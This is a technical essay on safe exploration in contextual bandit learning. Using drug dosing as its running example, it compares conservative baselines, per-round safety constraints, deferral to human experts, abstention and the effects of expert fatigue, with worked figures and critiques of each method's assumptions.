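The learner falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Its allowance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the worst-case shortfall from its optimistic choices grows only like the square root of their number, so the allowance eventually stays ahead. In the symbols used earlier, the number of baseline rounds is at most

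$$1 + \frac{114\,d^2(S\sqrt{\lambda}+R)^2}{\alpha r_l(\Delta_l+\alpha r_l)}\left[\log\frac{64\,d\,(S\sqrt{\lambda}+R)\,L}{\sqrt{\lambda\delta}\,(\Delta_l+\alpha r_l)}\right]^2$$

where $r_l$ is the lowest reward the baseline expects in any round and $\Delta_l$ is the least by which it falls short of the best action. (The theorem as printed omits the factor $\alpha r_l$ from the denominator, but the last line of the proof has it.) With ten features, the constants from the earlier regret example, a baseline worth 0.60 that is always at least 0.10 below the best action, and a tolerated loss of 10%, the bound is about 280 million rounds. No hospital will treat that many patients, so the theorem guarantees only that the conservative period ends at some point.

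Kazerouni and colleagues got more encouraging results in simulations with 100 actions, each with four features, and the tenth best action as the baseline. CLUCB met the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds at every level of tolerance, while the ordinary optimistic learner violated it in many of those rounds, especially when the tolerance was low. Over 40,000 rounds, CLUCB's average loss per round converged towards the ordinary learner's, and did so faster at higher tolerances.

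The extra regret is at most the number of baseline rounds times the baseline's per-round shortfall from the best treatment. The constraint therefore adds little regret if standard care is close to the best treatment, but a hospital then has less reason to use a learner.

Kazerouni and colleagues also wrote a version for a baseline whose exact expected reward is unknown. It compares the learner's lowest possible total reward with the baseline's highest. If the expected reward of standard care could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, and this range did not narrow, the first experiment would be delayed from round 10 to round 14.

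### Replacing the policy only when a better one is ready

CLUCB requires a linear model and must solve an optimisation problem for every decision. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) found this too slow for its text and search datasets, one of which has more than 60,000 features. Its alternative, SEA (Safe Exploration Algorithm), approves whole policies instead of single actions.

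The baseline policy makes every decision at first. SEA records each context, action and reward, along with the probability that the baseline gave to the action, and trains a new policy on these records by inverse-propensity scoring. After every round, it estimates a range for each policy's average reward. The new policy takes over when the lower end of its range is at least as high as the upper end of the current policy's range. Its decisions then provide the records for training the next policy.

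The half-width of each range after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2/\delta)}{t-1}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the reweighted rewards and $b$ is the largest reward divided by the smallest recorded probability. Suppose rewards are at most 1, the baseline takes its rarest action 1% of the time, and $\delta$ is 0.05. After 10,000 rounds, the first term alone is 0.086 for each policy, so the new one can't take over unless its estimated reward is at least 0.17 higher. After 100,000 rounds, 0.017 could be enough if the variance term were small.

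Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, which is 90% for their choice of $\delta$. The guarantee applies to each time separately, so it does not limit the chance that SEA deploys a worse policy at least once over a long run, though this never happened in their experiments.

In the first set of experiments, the learner had to label texts or images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. The baseline was right about 60% of the time on two datasets and 40% on the third. On the digits, SEA earned exactly as much as the baseline for the first 1,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds it was 1,721 correct labels ahead of the baseline, while Thompson sampling was 2,833 ahead. After a million, the gap between the two methods was fairly small, with SEA 337,578 ahead of the baseline and Thompson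 sampling 352,940 ahead. Among the unconstrained learners, which also started from the baseline's weights, only epsilon-greedy did significantly worse than the baseline, and only on a news dataset with very noisy rewards.

The second set simulated a search engine and its users' clicks on the results. In the hardest version, clicks were nearly random, with users clicking on a useless document 40% of the time and an excellent one 60% of the time. The table shows how much ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the baseline on average over ten million searches.

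| Dataset | Unconstrained online learner | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | +0.085 | 0 |
| Yahoo Webscope | +0.040 | 0 |
| Istella-s | −0.014 | 0 |

SEA avoided a loss on Istella-s, where nearly 90% of documents are irrelevant and most clicks are therefore misleading. On the other two datasets it never deployed a new policy, so it missed gains several times as large as the loss it avoided. When clicks were less noisy, SEA improved on the baseline on every dataset and did about as well as the online learner.

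Jagerman and colleagues also tested SEA without the confidence ranges, so that a new policy took over as soon as its estimated average was higher. This version never fell below the baseline in their settings either, and it usually learned faster when feedback was clean. The formal guarantee therefore reduced reward somewhat without preventing any observed harm. I expect the ranges to matter more in a hospital, where there are fewer records and a bad replacement is harder to undo.

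SEA also depends on the baseline having already explored. Jagerman and colleagues used an epsilon-greedy baseline, which takes random actions at a fixed rate. A baseline that starts every warfarin patient on the medium dose would give SEA no information about the other two doses. And because the guarantee covers average reward, a new policy could pass the test while doing worse for a minority of patients.

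### Limits that hold in every round

Under a per-round constraint, the learner must know some safe actions before it has any data. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) finds them by assuming a bound on the size of the unknown weights. The paper is motivated by systems such as power grids, where the operator must respect physical limits at every moment. In its model, an action $x$ has an expected loss $\langle\mu,x\rangle$ with unknown weights $\mu$, and it is safe if $\langle\mu,Bx\rangle \le c$, where the designer knows the matrix $B$ and the limit $c$. If $\mu$ has length at most $S$, every action with $\|Bx\| \le c/S$ is safe.

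Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. For the first $T'$ rounds it picks actions at random from this small set. After that, it finds the actions that are safe under every model in its confidence set and picks the one with the best optimistic estimate. The random phase is meant to make this second set large enough to include the best safe action, or actions close to it.

The length of the random phase depends on how far the best safe action lies inside the limit. If the designer knows this distance, $\Delta$, then on the order of $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ random rounds are enough, and regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. If the best action sits exactly at the limit, the data can never confirm that it is safe. After $n$ random rounds, the uncertainty about an action's cost is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner must stay about that far inside the limit and loses about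 that much in every later round. The total loss, roughly $n + T/\sqrt{n}$, is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

Amani and colleagues prove regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for this case and for the case where the designer does not know the distance. They leave open whether another algorithm could do better in their setting. The first case is probably common in medicine, since the best permitted dose of a toxic drug is often the highest that patients can tolerate.

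In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) assume a baseline action whose expected reward is at least a known amount $b_0$. They require every action the learner takes to have an expected reward above a lower level $b$. The learner explores by mixing the baseline with a small share of a random action. If the expected rewards of any two allowed actions differ by at most $D$, a share of $(b_0-b)/D$ is safe however bad the random action is. In their simulation, $b_0$ was 2.24, $b$ was 20% below $b_0$ and $D$ was 2, so the random share was 22.4%.

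As the data accumulate, the learner can replace the baseline in the mixture with an action it has shown to be at least as good. Once it has explored enough, it takes the action with the best estimate if the lower bound on that action's reward is above $b$. Its regret grows at most like $\sqrt{T}\log T$. In 250 simulated runs, CLUCB broke the per-round limit early on, while Khezeli and Bitar's learner never did. Their learner's regret grew faster at first because it protects each patient and not just the total reward.

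Pacchiano and colleagues combine the two ideas in a learner that needs no random phase. It keeps only actions whose highest plausible cost is under the limit $\tau$, then picks the one with the highest plausible reward, so it is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward. The designer supplies a safe action with known cost $c_0$ and reward $r_0$, where 1 is the highest possible reward.

Early on, the best action may lie outside the set that the learner can show to be safe, which breaks the usual argument for optimism. Pacchiano and colleagues repair it by widening the reward bonus by a factor of

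$$1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}$$

The wider bonus makes a cautious step from the safe action towards the best one look at least as valuable as the best action really is. The regret bound is larger than the unconstrained one by the same factor. If the safe dose has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2, and the cost limit is 0.3, the factor is 11. If the safe dose's cost is 0.29 instead, the factor rises to 101.

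Some of this regret is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a problem on which regret is at least the larger of $d\sqrt{T}/(8e^2)$ and $(1-r_0)/(21(\tau-c_0)^2)$, provided the run is long enough. With ten features, 250,000 rounds and a safe dose with reward $r_0 = 0.5$, the first expression is 85, and the second is 2.4 if the safe dose is 0.1 below the limit but 238 if it is only 0.01 below. A hospital whose standard dose is already near the toxicity limit therefore has little room for safe experiments, and every algorithm will learn slowly there.

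The theory also requires that the learner can approach any action gradually from the safe one. This is possible with doses, because the doses between the safe one and a higher one are also available, but not with unrelated drugs, because data on one drug give no information about the side effects of another. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no learner can satisfy the high-probability version of the constraint in that case, since the side effects may already exceed the limit in the first patient given a new drug. A learner can still satisfy their relaxed version for lotteries.

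Where no gradual approach exists, the alternative is to accept some unsafe actions and keep them few. *Acting Optimistically in Choosing Safe Actions* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) tests a learner that is optimistic about both safety and reward. The learner keeps any action whose risk might still be under the limit, so it needs no safe action to start from. The paper simulates this learner using results from a trial of an arthritis drug at five doses, with a limit of 21% on the infection rate. The best safe dose was 75 mg, with a response rate of 46.9% and an infection rate of 18.4%. The 300 mg dose had a higher response rate, 53.7%, but 29.3% of patients had infections.

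Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for this problem like that of Lai and Robbins. The bound comes to about 480 of 10,000 patients receiving 300 mg, and they would have about 50 more infections than if they had received 75 mg. The simulated learners were well within the theoretical upper limits. Chen and colleagues' learners treat the five doses as unrelated, but a learner that used the dose-response relationship could learn about high doses from low ones.

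### Limiting the cost that occurs

All these per-round methods limit the expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm, published in August 2026, enforces their realised-cost constraint in the dosing model with the known dose-response curve $g$.

After each patient, the learner divides the observed benefit and toxicity by $g$ to estimate what the full dose would have done. It fits one set of weights to the benefits and another to the toxicities. For the next patient, it calculates the highest plausible benefit and toxicity, then gives the largest dose that keeps toxicity under the limit with the required probability. If even the highest plausible benefit is negative, it gives no dose.

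The first patient arrives before there are any data, so the designer has to supply a bound $M$ on the expected toxicity of a full dose. The first dose must then satisfy

$$g(\alpha_1) \le \frac{\tau}{\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)} + M}$$

where $\kappa$ is the scale of the noise. With a limit of 0.3, noise of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.01 and a bound of 1, the denominator is 0.30 + 1, so the first patient can get about 23% of the full response. The dose itself may be much smaller. If $g$ is the square root of the dose, 23% of the response corresponds to about 5% of the full dose.

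Most of this caution comes from not knowing the toxicity. Suppose the patient's expected toxicity at full dose is 0.2. Once the learner has lowered the highest plausible value to 0.4, it can achieve 43% of the full response. If it knew the exact value, it could achieve 60%.

A failure probability of 1% permits 100 breaches among 10,000 patients. To permit only one, the designer has to set it to 0.01%. The first patient's share then falls only from 23% to 21%, and the share for a patient with known toxicity falls from 60% to 48%. If the noise is Gaussian, the formula overestimates the risk, and the 1% setting would lead to about 12 breaches instead of 100. The designer also has to choose a separate acceptable probability that the estimated toxicity weights are badly wrong, an error that could cause breaches for many patients at once.

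Regret grows like $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound does not depend on how strict the failure probability is. Stricter safety can still reduce the benefit to patients, because regret is measured against the best dose that meets the same constraint. If the constraint holds a patient to 60% of the response, the other 40% of the benefit is lost in every round and does not count as regret.

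Dragazis and Pacchiano ran simulations of 10,000 rounds each, with cost limits from 0.1 to 1.0. Their algorithm breached the limit in 0.02% of rounds, or about two rounds per run. The learner that limited only the expected cost did worst at the strictest limit. A variant of the algorithm that gave the first safe dose in half of the rounds had comparable regret, which may mean that the doses the algorithm learned to give were not much higher than the first one.

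They then used NASA records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, change in voltage as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the records and treated the fitted weights as the true ones. The test is therefore useful for checking the algorithm on large problems, but not for checking whether a linear model describes a real battery. They left tests on clinical data to future work.

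The model assumes that the noise shrinks with the dose, so a patient on a tiny dose provides as much information as one on the full dose. This makes learning look easier than it would be in a clinic. If the blood test for toxicity had an error of 0.1 at every dose, dividing by the first dose of 0.23 would raise the noise to 0.43, and the learner would need about 19 times as many patients on that dose to learn the same amount.

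### What the designer has to know first

Each method replaces part of the exploration with prior knowledge, and its guarantee is only as good as that knowledge.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CLUCB | The baseline's expected reward | If standard care is worth 0.70 and not 0.60, a treatment worth 0.55 passes the check for every patient, a loss of 21% |
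| SEA | The probability of every action in the records | If the recorded probability of a treatment is half the true one, its results count double and a worse policy can take over |
| Safe-LUCB | A bound on the weights, the matrix that links loss to safety, and the best action's distance from the limit | A bound that is too low makes some random actions unsafe; a distance that is too large only raises regret |
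| Khezeli and Bitar's method | A baseline arm, a lower bound on its reward and a bound on the weights | If the arm is worse than its lower bound, the first mixtures can fall below the safety level |
| Pacchiano and colleagues' method | A safe action and a bound on the weights; its cost and reward too, unless the learner first spends rounds measuring them | If its cost is higher than stated, the learner underestimates the cost of actions close to it |
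| Dragazis and Pacchiano's method | The dose-response curve, the noise scale and a bound on toxicity | If the toxicity of a full dose is 2 and not 1, the first dose has an expected cost of 0.46 against a limit of 0.3 |

All the methods that use confidence sets depend on the assumed noise scale. In the dosing example, if the noise is Gaussian with a scale of 0.2 instead of 0.1, a patient on 60% of the response has a 6.5% chance of exceeding the limit. Among 10,000 such patients, about 650 would exceed it, while the designer had allowed for 100.

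A safe action also has to stay safe for every patient who arrives. Pacchiano and colleagues assume one action that is available in every round and always has the same expected cost. Giving no drug meets this assumption, as does a dose of zero in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model. But that model counts only toxicity, so leaving a serious infection untreated counts as perfectly safe. Standard care is a more sensible starting point for such a patient, but its risks vary between patients, and the records may include few patients similar to the next one treated.

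Most of the guarantees also assume that the model is correct. Suppose toxicity rises slowly up to half the full dose and then much faster, so that a full dose has an expected cost of 0.6. A learner with a linear model and data from low doses only might predict 0.2, well under a limit of 0.3. Data from more patients on low doses would narrow the confidence range around this wrong prediction until it lay entirely below the limit, and the learner would then raise the dose. The linear algorithms do not test whether the model fits. Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid this error by having the designer supply the shape of the curve, but somebody has to measure that shape beforehand by giving patients high doses.

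## Letting the learner ask a human or decline to act

A hospital that can't be sure of a dose-response curve in advance may still have a doctor available. The learner can refer cases it is unsure about to the doctor or, if there is none, take no action. To do either, it has to recognise these cases before it acts. An optimistic learner already calculates a range of plausible rewards for each action, but it uses the range only to choose which action to try.

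### Asking when the range is wide

Su and colleagues use the width of that range as a safeguard. Their algorithm, MixUCB, is a version of LinUCB that can call on an expert. The designer sets a threshold $\Delta$, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner finds the optimistic action, the one with the highest upper bound.
2. It calculates the width $w_t$ of that action's range, which is the upper bound minus the lower bound.
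3. If $w_t \ge \Delta$, the expert chooses the action. Otherwise the learner takes the optimistic action and observes the reward.
4. It updates its confidence set with whatever it has learned.

In the three-dose example, the optimistic action is dose B, whose range runs from 0.35 to 0.85. That range is wider than a threshold of 0.1, so the doctor decides. If a dose's range extends $1/\sqrt{n}$ on each side of the estimate after $n$ outcomes, the learner needs more than 400 outcomes on a dose before it can give that dose without the doctor. Dose A has exactly 400, so it would still need the doctor.

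As long as the confidence set contains the true reward model, any action the learner takes unassisted is at most $\Delta$ worse than the best one. As in the regret proof, the loss in a round is at most the width of the chosen action's range. The regret proof bounds the sum of these losses, whereas MixUCB bounds each one separately.

Unlike a regret bound, this guarantee protects individual patients, but it limits only the loss in expected reward and doesn't cover the rounds in which the expert decides.

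### Learning from the expert

Su and colleagues consider experts who give the learner different amounts of feedback. In the least informative setting, the learner sees only which action the expert chose, as when a doctor takes over a patient's care and the system never receives the outcome. In a more informative setting, the learner also sees the outcome, and in the most informative, the expert scores every action.

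To learn from choices alone, the learner needs a model of how experts choose. Su and colleagues assume that the expert picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha f^*(x,a)}$, where $f^*$ is the true expected reward and $\alpha$ measures the expert's skill. At $\alpha = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Each choice is evidence that the chosen action has a high reward. Without this evidence, a learner that never saw the expert's outcomes might never narrow its ranges of plausible rewards, and so would keep asking the expert forever.

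For a linear model with $d$ features, the number of queries $Q$ satisfies

$$Q \le \frac{10\,d\,\max\{1,\beta_T\}}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\beta_T$ sets the size of the confidence set and grows like $d\log T$. Because $\log T$ grows so slowly, Su and colleagues describe the queries as a small part of a long run. The run has to be very long, though. With ten features, a threshold of 0.1, 1,000 rounds and the hidden constant in $\beta_T$ set to 1, the formula allows about 690,000 queries. It drops below one query per round only after about 1.4 million rounds, so for any ordinary hospital the theory permits a learner that asks about every patient.

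Su and colleagues also show that a threshold of about $(d^2c/T)^{1/3}$ gives the lowest regret bound, where $c$ is the expert's average loss per decision. With ten features, 10,000 patients and $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.1 and the regret bound is about 1,000. An expert who made all 10,000 decisions would also lose 1,000, and LinUCB's bound, of order $d\sqrt{T}$, is 1,000 as well. Over a million rounds, MixUCB's bound is no worse than LinUCB's only if the expert loses at most about 0.01 per decision. Over a long enough run, LinUCB therefore has the better regret bound, and only safety can justify asking an imperfect expert.

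### The MixUCB experiments

Su and colleagues ran four tests of 300 rounds, each with five random seeds.

| Test | Actions | Threshold | Expert, when only choosing actions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 3 | 0.75 | Noisy, $\alpha = 1$ | Less total reward than LinUCB unless the expert scored every action |
| Robot feeding | 6 | 0.5 | Noisy | Learning from the expert's choices worked better than learning from scores |
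| Heart disease, 297 patients | 2 | 0.625 | Always right | With choices only, more total reward than the best linear classifier |
| MedNIST, 120 medical images | 6 | 0.625 | Always right | LinUCB did poorly, and so did the linear reward model |

On the synthetic data, the learner stopped asking after about 100 rounds when it saw only the expert's choices, and within 30 rounds when it saw more than that. The theoretical limit for this test, again with the hidden constant set to 1, is about 3,650 queries in 300 rounds. The best evidence that the safeguard works is that the actions the learner chose without help never earned the very low or negative average rewards that LinUCB's actions earned early on.

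The two versions with a noisy expert still earned less in total than LinUCB, because the expert's mistakes outweighed the benefit of caution. At $\alpha = 1$, a simulated expert choosing among three doses with true benefits of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 would pick the best one only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. Rewards in the synthetic test varied more widely than this, which makes the best action easier to spot, but the expert still often chose badly.

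On the two medical datasets, by contrast, the expert gave the true label, so a learner that always asked would always have been right. Beating a linear classifier with that help is not surprising. The MedNIST task is also far from a clinical decision, since the learner only had to distinguish types of image, such as a hand X-ray and a breast MRI.

The short querying periods depended on thresholds and confidence widths that the researchers chose by hand to give "reasonably-sized confidence sets". In the synthetic test, ranges based on the theory's $d \log T$ would have been almost five times as wide, and in the robot test about 20 times as wide. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.75 is also loose. On a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.625 lets the learner choose, without help, an action that succeeds 40% of the time when another would always succeed.

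### When the reward model is wrong

The MedNIST result points to a more serious problem than a noisy expert, which is that a linear model predicts the rewards poorly even with all the data. Su and colleagues fitted two linear models in hindsight on the full data, a reward model to predict the reward of each label and a classifier only to pick the right label. The reward model reached 10% of the classifier's performance. Even if the classifier had been perfect, the reward model would have been right only 10% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing at random among six equally common types of image.

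The safety guarantee no longer holds when no linear model is correct, because its proof requires the confidence set to contain the true reward model. The width of the set then measures only how much the predictions of the remaining linear models differ, and this difference shrinks with more data whether or not any of the models is right.

Suppose standard care has a benefit of 0.50 for everyone. A new drug has a benefit of 0.80 for ordinary patients and 0.70 for those who either have kidney impairment or take a certain other medicine. For patients with both, the drugs interact and the benefit is zero. A linear model with a constant and one feature for each condition can only add the separate effects, so it predicts 0.60 for patients with both.

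If 2,000 patients from each of the first three groups have had the drug and no patient with both conditions has, LinUCB's formula with a constant of 1 still gives a range of plus or minus 0.04 for a patient with both conditions. The width of 0.08 is below a threshold of 0.1, so the learner gives the drug without asking. The expected loss is 0.50, five times what the guarantee allows.

The first bad results barely change the learner's prediction, because the model is also fitted to 6,000 other outcomes. Even if nobody from the other groups arrived in the meantime, more than 130 patients with both conditions would get the drug before the estimate for them fell below 0.50. The range keeps narrowing, so the learner never asks the doctor, who might have recognised the interaction at once. A designer could catch this by checking the model's errors separately for small groups of patients, but MixUCB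 doesn't include this check.

### Asking for help when errors are permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell model catastrophe without assuming linear rewards. The learner's only source of information is a mentor, whom it can ask which action to take. The learner aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as often as the mentor would, so the mentor need not be perfect. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to abandon the application.

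An assumption called local generalization replaces linearity. If the mentor recommends an action for one input, taking the same action for a nearby input increases the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. In the follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the features placed the two spots far apart.

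The assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of rounds with a query goes to zero, the worst-case probability of catastrophe goes to 1, even with a mentor who always avoids it. The proof uses a single feature between 0 and 1 and two actions:

1. Divide the interval into many small sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges.
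2. The safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in the next.
3. If there are far more sections than queries, the learner has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time.
4. With many more rounds than sections, the small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

With ten million rounds, 100,000 sections, 10,000 queries and $L = 1$, each wrong action has a risk of at most one in 200,000. The learner takes about 4.5 million wrong actions, and its chance of completing the run safely is about one in 77,000.

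A mentor whose policy is this irregular is impossible to imitate, so the positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary prediction problems. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, makes occasional random queries, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but asks the mentor when that policy recommends an action the mentor has never chosen for a similar input. The weights keep disagreements with the mentor rare, and the similarity check keeps the loss from each one small.

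For $n$ features and $T$ rounds, the number of queries grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, and the added probability of catastrophe shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$. Ignoring constants, a learner with one feature makes 100,000 queries in a million rounds, and the added probability of catastrophe is 0.14. With ten features, the learner queries in about 72% of the million rounds, and the probability formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. It takes $10^{42}$ rounds for the share of rounds with a query to fall to a tenth with ten features.

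The follow-up paper extends the method to problems where an action changes what the learner faces next, such as Heaven or Hell. The exponents are similar, and Plaut and colleagues call them "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is, which nobody has, and they say the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage". They expect that starting from existing data would considerably reduce the number of queries.

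### Declining to act without a mentor

A mentor may not be available for every deployed system. The algorithm in *Learning When Not to Learn* can only commit to an existing policy or abstain for a reward of 0. Liaw and Plaut had shown that some caution is necessary and that no amount of it helps if every input is far from familiar. Their algorithm works between these extremes:

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar inputs, with radius $\ln T$, and always abstains outside it.
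2. It divides the region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
3. In each bin it keeps the average reward from committing and a margin for uncertainty. It abstains permanently in that bin once the average, plus the margin, plus the most that rewards can vary within the bin, is below zero.
4. In all other bins it commits.

Inside the trusted region, the algorithm lets the policy commit in each bin until enough bad results accumulate. With one feature, 10,000 rounds, and both the noise scale and the rate limit $L$ equal to 1, the region has a radius of about 9. The algorithm closes a bin after about four bad results if committing there has an expected reward of −5, but it needs about 365 if the expected reward is −0.5. There are nearly 400 bins, so many mildly harmful ones would stay open for the whole run.

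The worst loss the algorithm can risk in a round is also about $L\ln T$, here around nine times the largest possible gain. Liaw and Plaut regard such a mistake as bad but not catastrophic because it is small compared with the total reward over a long run, but it might be catastrophic for the patient who suffers it.

Their Theorem 5.2 bounds the expected regret by a constant times

$$(\sigma^2+L)\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{1-\frac{1}{n+2}} + \bar\nu(\ln T)\,T$$

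where $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $\bar\nu(r)$ is the probability that an input lies at least $r$ from the origin. The first part covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers rewards lost by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the total grows more slowly than $T$.

How much more slowly depends on the number of features. With $L+\sigma^2$ and the constant set to 1, the first part drops below $T$ after about 24 million rounds for one feature, $10^{20}$ for two and $10^{390}$ for ten. This is mostly because each bin learns only from its own results, and the number of bins grows very quickly as features are added. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing evidence between neighbouring bins and expanding the region around bins that turn out to be safe, which resembles SafeOpt.

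Simulations ran for up to 500,000 rounds with a single feature. The cautious algorithm did well in all four settings. A standard optimistic learner did well in three but very badly in the fourth, where extreme inputs were common and committing on them was very harmful. However, if the inputs were distributed as in that fourth setting and the policy always worked, the cautious algorithm would turn away about 5% of cases for no benefit.

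The theorem also assumes that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution and that the designer knows $L$, $\sigma$ and $T$. A hospital that starts admitting sicker patients would break the first assumption.

### When doing nothing is the harmful choice

Abstaining is safe in this model only because Liaw and Plaut give it a reward of 0 for every input. That assumption is reasonable for a system that suggests trades, but declining to act is dangerous for a self-driving car on a motorway.

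Suppose untreated patients of a certain kind have an average score of −0.4, and a drug with unpleasant side effects raises it to −0.1. The algorithm compares −0.1 with 0, classifies the drug as harmful and permanently stops giving it. Each later patient in that bin then scores 0.3 lower on average than they would have with the drug. More data would only reinforce this error.

One possible fix is to score each treatment against the result of no treatment, but that result varies between patients, and someone has to know it in advance or learn it by leaving patients untreated. If treating and not treating might both be disastrous for a new kind of patient, the learner has no safe action and faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. A human expert can then help only by bringing outside knowledge, and only if the answer arrives before the learner has to act. MixUCB and the mentor algorithms all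 assume that it does, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres while its driver takes five seconds to respond.

### Experts who get tired or make mistakes

Asking also burdens the person who answers. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a feeding robot that weighs this burden against the risk of failure. The robot asks only if the highest plausible success rate of its second-best action exceeds the lowest plausible rate of its best action by more than the predicted workload of a question.

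This rule avoids some pointless questions. If doses A and C were the only options, dose A's lower bound of 0.65 would be above dose C's upper bound of 0.60, so the learner would not ask. MixUCB with a threshold of 0.1 would still ask, because its decision depends only on the width of dose A's range.

In a trial with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, the robot picked up pieces of banana, carrot and melon. It mostly asked about the banana. Its success rate was 26% higher than LinUCB's, and users' workload rose 47% less than when the robot always asked.

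The predicted burden of questions came from an online study of 106 people, and the simulation results depended heavily on which participants the workload model was based on. A robot that never asked had a success rate of 0.29, and one that always asked reached 0.73. When the model was based on people without mobility limitations, the selective robot asked questions about 87% of the foods and reached 0.67. When it was based on people who had such limitations, or therapists simulating them, the robot asked questions about 33% and reached only 0.34. Sparing the users who found questions more tiring therefore removed most of the benefit of asking. That is tolerable when a failure means a dropped piece of banana, but it would not be if a failure meant a wrong dose of insulin.

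Tiredness also makes the human's answers worse. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, a difference of about 110 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models experts who tire as they are sent more cases. The simulated experts' accuracy rises briefly, then falls. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy would be about 94% after 50 cases, 73% after 100 and 51% after 150. The proposed system tracks the expert's workload and keeps the number of referrals within set limits. It was more accurate than methods that assume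 the expert's accuracy is constant, although the simulated experts followed the kind of curve the system was designed for.

MixUCB's questions are badly timed for such an expert. Its ranges are widest at the start, so it asks most of its questions close together in the first rounds, when it also learns the most from the answers. Spreading the early cases among several doctors or over several weeks would help, but the query bound doesn't account for either.

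A tired expert can also mislead the learner after the shift has ended. Suppose one treatment is better than another by 0.2 and the learner assumes a skill of $\alpha = 10$. A doctor with that skill picks the better treatment 88% of the time. If fatigue halves the skill, the figure drops to 73%, and the learner, still assuming $\alpha = 10$, estimates a difference of only 0.1. A doctor who always chooses an old drug out of habit would do more damage, because the learner would count every choice as evidence for the drug. In both cases the confidence set may exclude the true rewards, and the safety guarantee for unassisted actions then fails.

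Mou and colleagues account for changes in an expert's reliability by using whether the expert's latest observed answer was right to decide who should handle the next case. In tests on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this method outperformed a system that ignored time, though the experts were again simulated. The training data included the right answers, so the system didn't have to explore to find them.

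The system still faces a small exploration problem. It observes the expert's performance only on cases it refers, and between referrals it keeps the last result it observed. If it stops referring cases to a radiologist who has begun to make mistakes, it can't detect that she has recovered after a break unless it sends her a case while it still rates her as unreliable.
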